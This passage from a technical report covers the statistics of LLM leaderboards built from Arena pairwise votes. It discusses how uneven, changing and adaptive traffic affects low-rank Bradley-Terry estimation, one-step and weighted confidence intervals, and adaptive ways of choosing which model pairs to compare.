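(relative share of the task) × (relative share of one model) × (relative share of the other).

If a task and two models each have 30% of an even share, their cell has 2.7% of an even share (0.3³). In the simulation with 200 tasks and 200 models, tenfold differences among tasks and among models produce a more than thousandfold difference between cells. The rarest cell typically has about 1% of an even share. If task and model shares are both proportional to 1/rank, the rarest cell has about 0.5% of an even share.

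These figures make the traffic look worse than it is for low-rank estimation, which depends mainly on the total votes for each task and each model. Imbalances in the task totals and model totals do not multiply each other, but the bound on individual cells worsens roughly as the cube of the smallest share when tasks and models are equally uneven.

### Traffic that changes over time

Arena's pool of models and mix of prompts change over time. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records new models on three consecutive days in October 2026. According to Singh and colleagues, Russian prompts rose from 1% to 15.7% of the total between April 2023 and December 2024, and non-English prompts as a whole rose from 23.9% to 43.5% between April 2023 and January 2025.

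Over a long period, such changes link tasks to pairs even if the matching rule ignores the prompt. If two periods have equal numbers of votes, and Russian makes up 1% of prompts in the first and 15.7% in the second, then 8.35% of all votes are on Russian prompts. A traffic model that treats tasks and pairs as independent would predict the same share for a model active only in the first period, but the true share is 1%. Analysts who combine several years of data therefore need pair probabilities that depend on the task, or separate estimates for each period.

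Singh and colleagues showed the effect on a single overall ranking by simulating four models and two kinds of task, with the task mix changing halfway through 2,000 battles. Retiring one model at that point changed the final order of all four, because that model's record reflected mostly the first kind of task. A score table could keep the two kinds of task separate, but it would have few votes for estimating the retired model's scores on the second kind.

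Turnover also prevents some pairs from being compared. Suppose that 427 models pass through the site in sequence, with 60 active at a time and each new arrival replacing the oldest. Only 23,423 of the 90,951 pairs, or 26%, are ever active together. The comparison graph resembles the path design with extra links between nearby models, since early models connect to late ones only through many intermediate models. If every pair that is active together receives the same number of votes, the spectral gap is about 3% of its maximum. Keeping a few models on the site throughout would increase the gap by giving early and late models common opponents.

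In this example, the lower bound holds among the active models at every moment but fails for the combined data. If the active pool stays at 60 models while the total number of models keeps growing, the fraction of pairs that are ever compared goes to zero.

### Traffic that depends on past votes

The theorem of Li and colleagues assumes that observations are independent draws from one fixed sampling law. Adaptive rules violate this assumption because they choose the next pair using earlier results. They change the distribution of pairs, but each vote can still follow the Bradley-Terry model once the platform has chosen the pair.

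Even a simple popularity rule can have this property. Under the 2025 weights, new models received extra battles based only on how many votes they had, but the extra battles for the top ten depended on which models had won. If a model enters the top ten through luck, the extra votes tend to correct its score quickly. The error lasts longer for an equally good model that misses the top ten through bad luck, because it receives fewer votes.

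Rules designed to save votes can leave most pairs unsampled. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) tests one pair of models at a time on adaptively chosen prompts and uses the outcomes in a sorting algorithm. Merge sort, for example, ranks 427 models by comparing at most 3,332 pairs, less than 4% of all pairs. This is efficient if one consistent order exists, but it is as far from near-uniform sampling as the star design.

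*Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) presents another adaptive method, which learns which model to recommend for each prompt. The method avoids fitting a separate model for every pair because the starting data may have no comparisons for some pairs. The paper compares adaptive with uniform collection on several datasets, including Arena 140K.

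### Estimating the sampling law from logs

The platform can record the exact probability of drawing each pair. Outsiders usually see only the tasks, models and votes, so they must estimate these probabilities from counts. If a pair has probability p, its observed frequency after n independent votes has a relative error of about 1/√(np).

Estimating each of the 4,350 cells in the Arena 140K table separately is not very accurate. The cells average 18.7 votes, which gives a typical relative error of 23%. For a cell with a tenth of an even share, the error is 73%. A cell with no votes gets an estimated probability of zero, but after 81,150 votes its true probability could still be as high as 0.16 of an even share, at 95% confidence.

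The smallest observed frequency is also a misleading estimate of the lower bound. Even if sampling were perfectly uniform, the smallest of the 4,350 cell counts would typically be about five votes, or 27% of the average. Using this minimum would give an estimated lower bound of 0.27 when the true value is 1.

The product model requires far fewer estimates. An average task has 8,115 votes and an average model appears in 5,410, so their shares have relative errors of about 1.1% and 1.4%. Each cell combines one task and two models, so its relative error is about 2.2%. This agrees with Li and colleagues, who show that the error under this model is of order √((d_t + d_m)/n). The popularities q differ slightly from the models' shares of appearances because a model cannot meet itself, but a few rounds of correction recover them.

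This accuracy depends on the product model being right. Analysts can check this by comparing predicted and observed vote counts. Counts for each pair of models would show a preference for similar opponents, and counts for each combination of task and model would show the change in Russian prompts. Splitting the log whenever the platform changes its policy or its pool of models removes some of these problems, but leaves fewer votes for each estimate.

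### Finer categories

Users of task leaderboards want specific categories, and LMArena has been adding them. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* for November 2025 lists a new Expert category and eight occupational ones, such as law and medicine. Only 5.5% of prompts fall in Expert, compared with about a third in the older Hard category.

These categories overlap, but a score table assigns each vote to one task. One way to remove the overlap is to cross the categories, so that "expert medicine" and "other medicine" become separate tasks. Eight occupations then give 16 tasks, so an even share is 6.25% of the votes. If Expert prompts were spread equally over the occupations, each expert task would have 0.69% of the votes, or 11% of an even share. If an occupation had only 30% of an even share, its expert task would have 3.3% of an even share. Crossing two classifications multiplies their imbalances,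 as in the product model.

Repeated splitting can turn mild imbalances into a steep power law. If every category splits into one part with 70% of its votes and another with 30%, eight rounds produce 256 tasks, and the rarest has 0.6⁸, or 1.7%, of an even share. As the number of tasks d grows, this fraction falls as d^(−0.74), much faster than under the 1/rank law.

Uneven splits cause this decline, not the number of categories alone. Dividing every category into the same number of equal parts leaves all relative probabilities unchanged. Dividing only the largest category raises the relative probabilities of the others, because the even share becomes smaller. For example, a category with 3% of the votes has a relative probability of 0.3 among ten tasks and 0.6 among twenty, but it receives 1,800 of 60,000 votes in both cases.

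## Estimation and inference under uneven traffic

A leaderboard for one task is hard to use without knowing how precise each score gap is. The entrywise theorem describes how quickly the largest error in the table shrinks, but it does not give an interval for any particular gap. In *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion*, Li and colleagues obtain intervals by adding a correction to a first low-rank fit. One version of the correction uses the platform's actual sampling distribution to calculate how much information the votes provide. The other reweights the votes to imitate uniform traffic. Both require lower bounds on sampling probabilities, but rare comparisons usually hurt the second version far more.

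### The one-step estimator

Suppose a first fit puts the gap between two models at 0.8, and the leader then wins 62 of 100 fresh votes. At a gap of 0.8 it should have won 69%, so the average residual is −0.07. Dividing this by the Fisher information at 0.8 (0.214) gives a correction of −0.33, which lowers the estimate to 0.47. Maximum likelihood on the same 100 votes gives 0.49. The correction is a single step of Newton's method, so statisticians call the result a one-step estimator.

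A vote on one cell of a score table also carries information about other gaps through the shared factors, so the correction has to weight each residual by its relevance to the target. We write the target as ⟨Γ, Θ⟩, where Γ = e_t(e_a − e_b)ᵀ for the gap between models a and b on task t. The procedure has six steps.

1. Split the votes into K folds, set one fold aside and fit a low-rank table Θ̂ to the others.
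2. Find the tangent space of Θ̂, which contains the small changes that keep every row centred and, to first order, keep the rank at r. Let P be the projection onto it.
3. Compute the information operator G, defined by ⟨U, GV⟩ = E[I(η)⟨U, X⟩⟨V, X⟩] with η = ⟨X, Θ̂⟩, and restrict it to the tangent space as A = PGP.
4. Solve AH = PΓ for the direction H.
5. Average (Y − σ(η))⟨H, X⟩ over the votes set aside, and add the result to ⟨Γ, Θ̂⟩.
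6. Repeat for every fold and average the K estimates. The mean square of the terms in step 5, divided by n, estimates the squared standard error.

Uneven traffic enters the calculation through the expectation in step 3, which is taken over the sampling law. The analyst can replace this expectation with an average over the votes used for the fit, without specifying any sampling probabilities.

If Δ is the error of the first fit, the uncorrected estimate is off by ⟨Γ, Δ⟩, and the correction averages about −⟨GH, Δ⟩. The equation in step 4 makes these two terms cancel for every Δ in the tangent space, which leaves terms of order Δ². The variance of this version, which Li and colleagues call efficient, is ⟨PΓ, A⁻¹PΓ⟩/n, and they prove that no unbiased estimator can have a smaller one.

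### Score whitening and inverse-probability weighting

The second version avoids inverting A. It first divides each residual by the Fisher information, which Li and colleagues call score whitening. Under the Bradley-Terry model, (Y − σ(η))/I(η) equals 1/σ(η) if the first model wins and −1/σ(−η) if it loses, so each outcome counts in inverse proportion to its own probability. The method then multiplies by w = q/p, where p is the cell's real sampling probability and q is its probability under uniform sampling. After both steps the information operator is a multiple of the identity on centred tables, and the direction is simply

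H = [d_t(d_m − 1)/2] PΓ.

However, a few votes can dominate the average. An upset in a match with a gap of 4 has a whitened residual of about 56 in absolute value, compared with 2 for any result in an even match. If that match is also in a cell with 1% of an even share, it gets a weight of 100, and the weighted residual is about 5,600 in absolute value.

### What a rare comparison costs

To see how a small probability enters each method, suppose there are only two pairs of models, each evenly matched. One pair receives 99% of the n votes and the other 1%, so their weights are about 0.5 and 50.

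| What the votes measure | Variance, efficient | Variance, whitened and weighted |
|---|---|---|
| both pairs measure the same quantity | 4/n | 101/n |
| only the rare pair measures the target | 400/n | 400/n |

In the first case, the common pair supplies nearly all the information, and the efficient method uses it. Weighting gives the two pairs equal influence, although one has hardly any votes. In the second case, changing the target alters almost none of the votes, so the restricted operator is nearly singular and its inverse is large. This makes the estimate imprecise under either method.

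Under a low-rank model, many rare cells fall in the first situation because other votes on the same task and models inform the same factors. A rare task's own weights fall in the second. The efficient method therefore loses precision when a task is rare, but much less when only an isolated cell is rare, whereas weighting loses precision in both cases.

### The variance and the normalisation in the weighted theorem

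The variance of the weighted estimator follows from its leading term, w(Y − σ(η))⟨H, X⟩/I(η). Given the cell, the squared residual has mean I(η), so the expected square under the real law is

E_p[w²⟨H, X⟩²/I(η)] = E_q[w⟨H, X⟩²/I(η)],

because pw = q. One factor of w remains. Theorem 5.3 of Li and colleagues instead reuses their variance formula for uniform traffic, which has no weight in it. Their Appendix E bounds the remainder terms under weighting but does not recompute the variance of the leading term. In the two-pair example the printed formula gives 4/n where the correct value is 101/n. A nominal 95% interval based on it would be five times too narrow and would contain the true value about 30% of the time. Squaring the weighted terms themselves, as in step 6, gives the right answer.

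The theorem's condition on the sampling law also needs a different normalisation. It requires c_p/(d_t d_m) ≤ p ≤ C_p/(d_t d_m) for every cell and sets q = 1/(d_t d_m). But d_t d_m is the number of entries in the table, not the number of cells. A uniform law gives each cell

2/(d_t d_m(d_m − 1)),

which is 1/3,980,000 for 200 tasks and 200 models, compared with 1/40,000 in the stated condition. Adding the stated lower bound over all cells shows that c_p can be at most 2/(d_m − 1), or about 0.01 for 200 models, so no fixed c_p works as models are added. With the uniform probability in place of 1/(d_t d_m), near-uniform sampling implies the condition, with c_p = c_ν c_π and C_p = C_ν C_π.

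Li and colleagues also write the direction as d_t d_m PΓ, which differs from the formula above by a factor of about two. They treat this factor as a harmless constant, which is true in an upper bound on the error but not in the estimator, where doubling the correction turns an initial error of 0.1 into one of −0.1. Their simulations evidently used the right scale, because halving the standard errors they report for the whitened method would put them below the efficiency bound.

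### Why the lower bounds do not guarantee efficient intervals

When scores are bounded, the lower bounds on the sampling probabilities keep the smallest eigenvalue of A at order 1/(d_t d_m). The efficient method also has two requirements that no such bound guarantees.

The first is alignment between the target and the tangent space. The gap between models a and b on task t is w_tᵀ(ℓ_a − ℓ_b), the product of the task's weights and the difference in the models' strengths. To first order, the error in this gap is the sum of two terms: the error in w_t multiplied by ℓ_a − ℓ_b, and the error in the strength difference multiplied by w_t. If w_t and ℓ_a − ℓ_b are both close to zero, these terms nearly vanish and the product of the two errors dominates. That product is not normal even if both errors are, so the usual interval fails even when votes are spread evenly across tasks and models.

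Li and colleagues rule this out by assuming that ‖PΓ‖_F is at least a fixed multiple of ‖Γ‖_F/√d_min, where d_min is the smaller dimension of the table. Score gaps do not in general lie entirely in the tangent space, although Li and colleagues remark that they do. For a typical gap in a 200 × 200 table of rank 3, the projection keeps about 3% of Γ's squared length. The condition requires a fixed multiple of 0.5%, so typical gaps satisfy it. The gap between two nearly identical models may not satisfy it on a task where all models are nearly tied.

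The other requirement concerns a number C_A. When the restricted inverse A⁻¹ is applied to a table with entries between −1 and 1, it gives entries no larger than C_A d_t d_m. The eigenvalue bound controls only the overall size of the result, which can be moderate even when one entry is very large. Li and colleagues show that C_A is at least a constant and at most of order √d̄, where d̄ is the larger dimension. Their proof that the estimates are approximately normal requires n to be much larger than C_A² d̄, up to logarithmic factors.

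For a square table with side d, this means order d votes at best and order d² at worst. With d = 200, that is 200 or 40,000 votes before constants and logarithms, which could raise both figures a great deal. The difficulty arises because some votes are more informative than others, so G moves a low-rank change out of the tangent space. Li and colleagues do not give an example of a table that reaches √d̄, so the worst case may be an artefact of the proof.

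C_A provably stays constant if traffic is uniform and all scores are small enough. That argument does not carry over to uneven traffic, even for equally strong models, because the sampling probabilities still vary. Whitening and weighting are attractive in theory because they remove C_A, but the evidence so far suggests that their drawbacks outweigh this benefit in practice.

### Simulated uneven traffic

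Li and colleagues simulated tables with 200 tasks, 200 models, rank 5 and scores between −5 and 5. For uneven traffic, they used the mildly uneven Dirichlet shares described earlier. The results below are for one model's score on one task. Coverage is the fraction of nominal 95% intervals that contained the true score.

| Traffic | Method | Coverage | Median standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | efficient | 0.942 | 0.377 |
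| Uniform | whitened | 0.940 | 0.481 |
| Uneven | efficient, known probabilities | 0.936 | 0.372 |
| Uneven | efficient, estimated probabilities | 0.936 | 0.372 |
| Uneven | whitened and weighted, known probabilities | 0.942 | 0.574 |
| Uneven | whitened and weighted, estimated probabilities | 0.944 | 0.571 |

With 500 runs, simulation error in the coverage is about 0.01, so none of these figures is clearly different from 95%, but the standard errors do differ. Under uneven traffic, weighting would need about 2.4 times as many votes to match the precision of the efficient method. Uneven traffic left the efficient method's standard error almost unchanged and raised that of the whitened method by 19%. We would expect a rise because of the extra factor of w in the variance. That factor averages about 1.95 over all cells for such traffic, though the effect on one target depends on how popular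 its task and model are.

These results are encouraging for mild imbalance but provide little evidence about severe imbalance. They concern a single entry, and even the rarest task in a 200-task Dirichlet draw typically gets about a fifth of an even share. The uniform-traffic experiments also used between 30,000 and 100,000 votes, close to or above d² = 40,000, so they do not show whether the efficient method works with far fewer than d² votes, where a large C_A would matter. Intervals for the chance that one model beats another were less reliable, with the efficient method's coverage at 0.890 for 60,000 votes and 0.900 for 80,000.

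### Arena votes

Li and colleagues repeatedly drew 20% of the votes from the Arena data, which cover ten tasks and thirty models. They applied three methods to each subsample, using rank 3 for the low-rank methods, and compared the results with separate Bradley-Terry fits to all the votes. The table gives the standard deviation of each estimate over 500 subsamples.

| Target | Separate fits | Whitened and weighted | Efficient |
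|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's score in mathematics | 0.199 | 0.355 | 0.151 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro minus Claude Opus 4 in mathematics | 0.248 | 0.503 | 0.203 |
| Chance that Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Claude Opus 4 in mathematics | 0.055 | 0.115 | 0.047 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro minus o3 in technical coding | 0.140 | 0.378 | 0.116 |

Weighting did worse than separate fits on all four targets, even though it used the low-rank structure. Its estimates varied 1.8 to 2.7 times as much. The efficient method was the most precise throughout, and its advantage over separate fits grew as votes became scarcer.

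| Share of votes | Votes | SD, separate fits | SD, efficient | Coverage, separate fits | Coverage, efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16,230 | 0.160 | 0.129 | 0.977 | 0.954 |
| 10% | 8,115 | 0.298 | 0.203 | 0.956 | 0.952 |
| 5% | 4,058 | 0.379 | 0.252 | 0.945 | 0.932 |
| 2% | 1,623 | 2.245 | 0.408 | 0.947 | 0.915 |

The coverage figures need care because the benchmark also comes from separate fits, computed from votes that include each subsample. If Li and colleagues drew the subsamples without replacement, an accurate interval from separate fits would contain the benchmark 97.2% of the time with 20% of the votes and 95.2% of the time with 2%. The separate fits come close to these rates, but the efficient intervals fall short, especially with few votes. The shortfall may come partly from real differences between tasks that three factors miss and partly from noise in the benchmark.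 For Gemini's mathematics score, the benchmark's standard error is about 0.12, not far below the efficient estimate's 0.151.

In *Low Rank for Rank*, Li and colleagues report that low-rank fits also substantially improve top-K recovery on Arena data when votes per task are scarce. A benchmark built by fitting each task separately to the full data favours separate fits more as the subsample grows. Their error relative to the benchmark must fall to zero as the subsample approaches the full data, whereas a low-rank fit cannot match the benchmark exactly unless the benchmark has low rank. Separate fits would therefore eventually score better even if the low-rank fit were closer to the truth. Predicting held-out votes for each task would be a fairer test.

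### From intervals to ranks

A rank depends on many gaps between models. Thirty models on one task have 435 pairwise gaps. If each gap had a 95% interval, an average of about 22 intervals would miss the true value. A Bonferroni correction would widen every interval by raising the multiplier from 1.96 to about 3.9.

Li and colleagues use a less wasteful method that exploits the dependence between the gaps. Each vote has an influence value for each gap, which is its term in the one-step correction. The method multiplies each vote's influence values by one random normal number drawn for that vote, sums the results for each gap, and records the largest standardised sum across all gaps. After many repetitions, the 95th percentile of these maxima becomes the common multiplier for the intervals. The intervals give each model a range of possible ranks and classify it as in the top K, outside it or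 unresolved. On the Arena data, this method settled more cases than separate fits did. For a task with few votes, "unresolved" is also more useful than a rank determined by the penalty or by alphabetical order.

### Trimmed weights and estimated probabilities

Analysts often cap large weights. In an ordinary weighted average, a cap makes rare observations count too little. In the one-step estimator it leaves part of the first fit's error uncorrected. If w̃ is the capped weight, the remaining bias is

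E_q[(1 − w̃/w)⟨Δ, X⟩⟨H, X⟩],

so cells with untouched weights contribute nothing to it.

In the two-pair example, if both pairs measure the same quantity, capping the weight of 50 at 5 reduces the variance from 101/n to 2/n but leaves 45% of the initial error. With 10,000 votes and an initial error of 0.1, the bias is 0.045 and the standard error is 0.014, so a nominal 95% interval would miss the true value about 89% of the time. Recomputing the direction for the capped weights removes this bias and gives a variance of 6.6/n, close to the efficient 4/n, but it requires the operator inversion that weighting was meant to avoid. Trimming is therefore most useful when the first fit is already accurate on the rare cells, or when the analyst is willing to solve for H again.

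Using estimated probabilities instead of known ones does little harm. An error in a weight multiplies a residual whose mean is zero given the cell, so it has no first-order effect on the estimate. Li and colleagues show that the remaining effect is of the order of the relative error in the weights times the entrywise error of the first fit. This explains why known and estimated probabilities gave nearly identical results in their simulation.

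The argument requires the relative error to be small in every cell, which is realistic when the product model of traffic holds. The product model held in the simulation, but Arena's matching rules have not always been so simple. The argument also depends on the Bradley-Terry model. If preferences contain cycles, the residuals no longer average zero in every cell, so the weights affect which compromise between the conflicting preferences the method estimates.

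### Votes that depend on earlier votes

Adaptive matching violates the assumption of independent votes, which can bias simple averages. Suppose two models are equally good and the platform collects a second vote only if A wins the first. A's win rate is 0 half the time, 1 a quarter of the time and 0.5 a quarter of the time, so it averages 0.375 instead of 0.5. The sum of the residuals (each result minus its expected value of 0.5) still averages zero, because it is −0.5 half the time, 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise.

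The residuals in a one-step correction keep this property as long as H and the first fit are computed only from earlier votes. Random folds violate that condition, since a vote in one fold may have influenced which pair appeared in another. Splitting the log by time avoids the problem. The platform should also record the probability it used at each vote, because a single average probability would give the wrong weights. Approximate normality also requires the accumulated information to stabilize, which can fail if a few early results determine which models get traffic.

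*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* tests each pair of models without normal approximations. The test keeps two evidence scores, one for each possible winner, both starting at 1. Each vote multiplies the winning model's score by a factor above 1 and the other's by a factor below 1, with a weight that corrects for the adaptive choice of prompt. Testing stops when either score reaches 20, and if the models are not exactly tied, the chance of naming the wrong winner is then at most 5%. This bound holds at any stopping time, even if the rule for choosing prompts is poor. The method draws a fixed share κ of prompts from the target distribution, so no weight can exceed 1/κ.

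### Reserving votes for rare comparisons

A platform can apply the same idea to pairs by reserving a fraction ε of battles for uniformly random pairs, as described earlier. Every pair's weight is then at most 1/ε, and each task's spectral gap is at least ε times its maximum. If votes carry equal information, the variance of any score gap is at most 1/ε times its value under uniform sampling.

Setting aside 5% of the votes raises standard errors from the remaining 95%, which still follow the platform's preferred rule, by at most 2.6%. For the two groups of 15 models that voters otherwise never compare, 5% of 11,600 votes would give about 300 comparisons across the groups. That is enough to estimate the offset between the groups with a standard error of about 0.12, whereas without these comparisons the offset is not identified.

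Sampling model pairs uniformly does not add votes to a task that few visitors ask about. Guaranteeing a minimum ν_t requires more prompts for that task, which the platform could recruit or take from an archive. If 60,000 votes are divided among 200 tasks with shares proportional to 1/rank, the least popular task has about 51 votes. Bringing every task up to at least 150 would take almost 20,000 new votes if they were spread evenly across tasks, but about 8,800 if they went only to tasks below 150. In either case, recruited prompts may differ from what visitors would have asked. A paid contributor's legal questions may be easier than a lawyer's, and the leaderboard would then measure performance on a somewhat different task.

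### Adaptive pair selection

Reserved votes protect against gaps in coverage, whereas adaptive selection is designed to gain as much information as possible from each vote. In *Fewer Battles, More Gain*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) choose pairs by Fisher information under two classical criteria. A-optimality minimises the total variance of the estimated scores, and D-optimality maximises the determinant of the information matrix, which shrinks the scores' joint region of uncertainty. Liu, Wang and colleagues report better information efficiency and more reliable results than existing methods on simulated and real data.

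D-optimality favors the votes that most increase the determinant of the information matrix. One more vote on a pair multiplies this determinant by 1 + IR, where I is the vote's Fisher information and R is the current variance of that pair's score gap. If a new model has 10 votes and the established models have 1,000 each, R is usually much larger for pairs that include the new model, so D-optimality directs traffic to those pairs unless I is much smaller for them.

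| Next comparison | Fisher information | Variance of the gap | IR |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model against an equal | 0.25 | 0.404 | 0.101 |
| New model against one 4 points away | 0.018 | 0.404 | 0.007 |
| Two established equals | 0.25 | 0.008 | 0.002 |

The rule quickly directs votes to models that have few, which reduces the unevenness that matters most for low-rank estimation. But it does not guarantee a minimum number of votes for lopsided pairs, and it relies on current scores to identify them. Reserving a share of votes for uniform sampling would address both weaknesses.

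*Sample Efficient Ranking* uses a more adaptive design, in which a sorting algorithm requests pairs of models to compare and a language model predicts which prompts will separate them. It measures quality by the average agreement between the final order and the recorded votes. The table compares quicksort, with error tolerances adapted to each pair, against a Bradley-Terry fit to all the votes.

| Data | Models | Share of votes used | Agreement, adaptive | Agreement, Bradley-Terry on all votes |
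|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena 140K | 46 | 9.7% | 61.0% | 62.6% |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations | 19 | 21.8% | 59.3% | 59.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 17 | 6.8% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

A random order scores about 50%, so on Arena data the method achieved 87% of the Bradley-Terry fit's improvement over chance with a tenth of the votes. The choice of prompts seems to account for only a modest part of the saving, since chosen prompts needed fewer votes than random ones in 57% to 59% of trials. With a constant error tolerance, quicksort used 15.0% of the Arena votes and scored 61.9%, so the adaptive tolerances saved votes but reduced quality somewhat. The main comparison lacks a Bradley-Terry fit to a random tenth of the votes, which would show how much adaptivity adds.

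Sorting produces one overall order and skips most pairs, so the comparisons it records are a poor basis for a score table. The preferences in these datasets contain cycles, so the skipped results do not always follow from the recorded ones. Collecting some votes on uniformly chosen pairs would show where inferring them gives the wrong answer.
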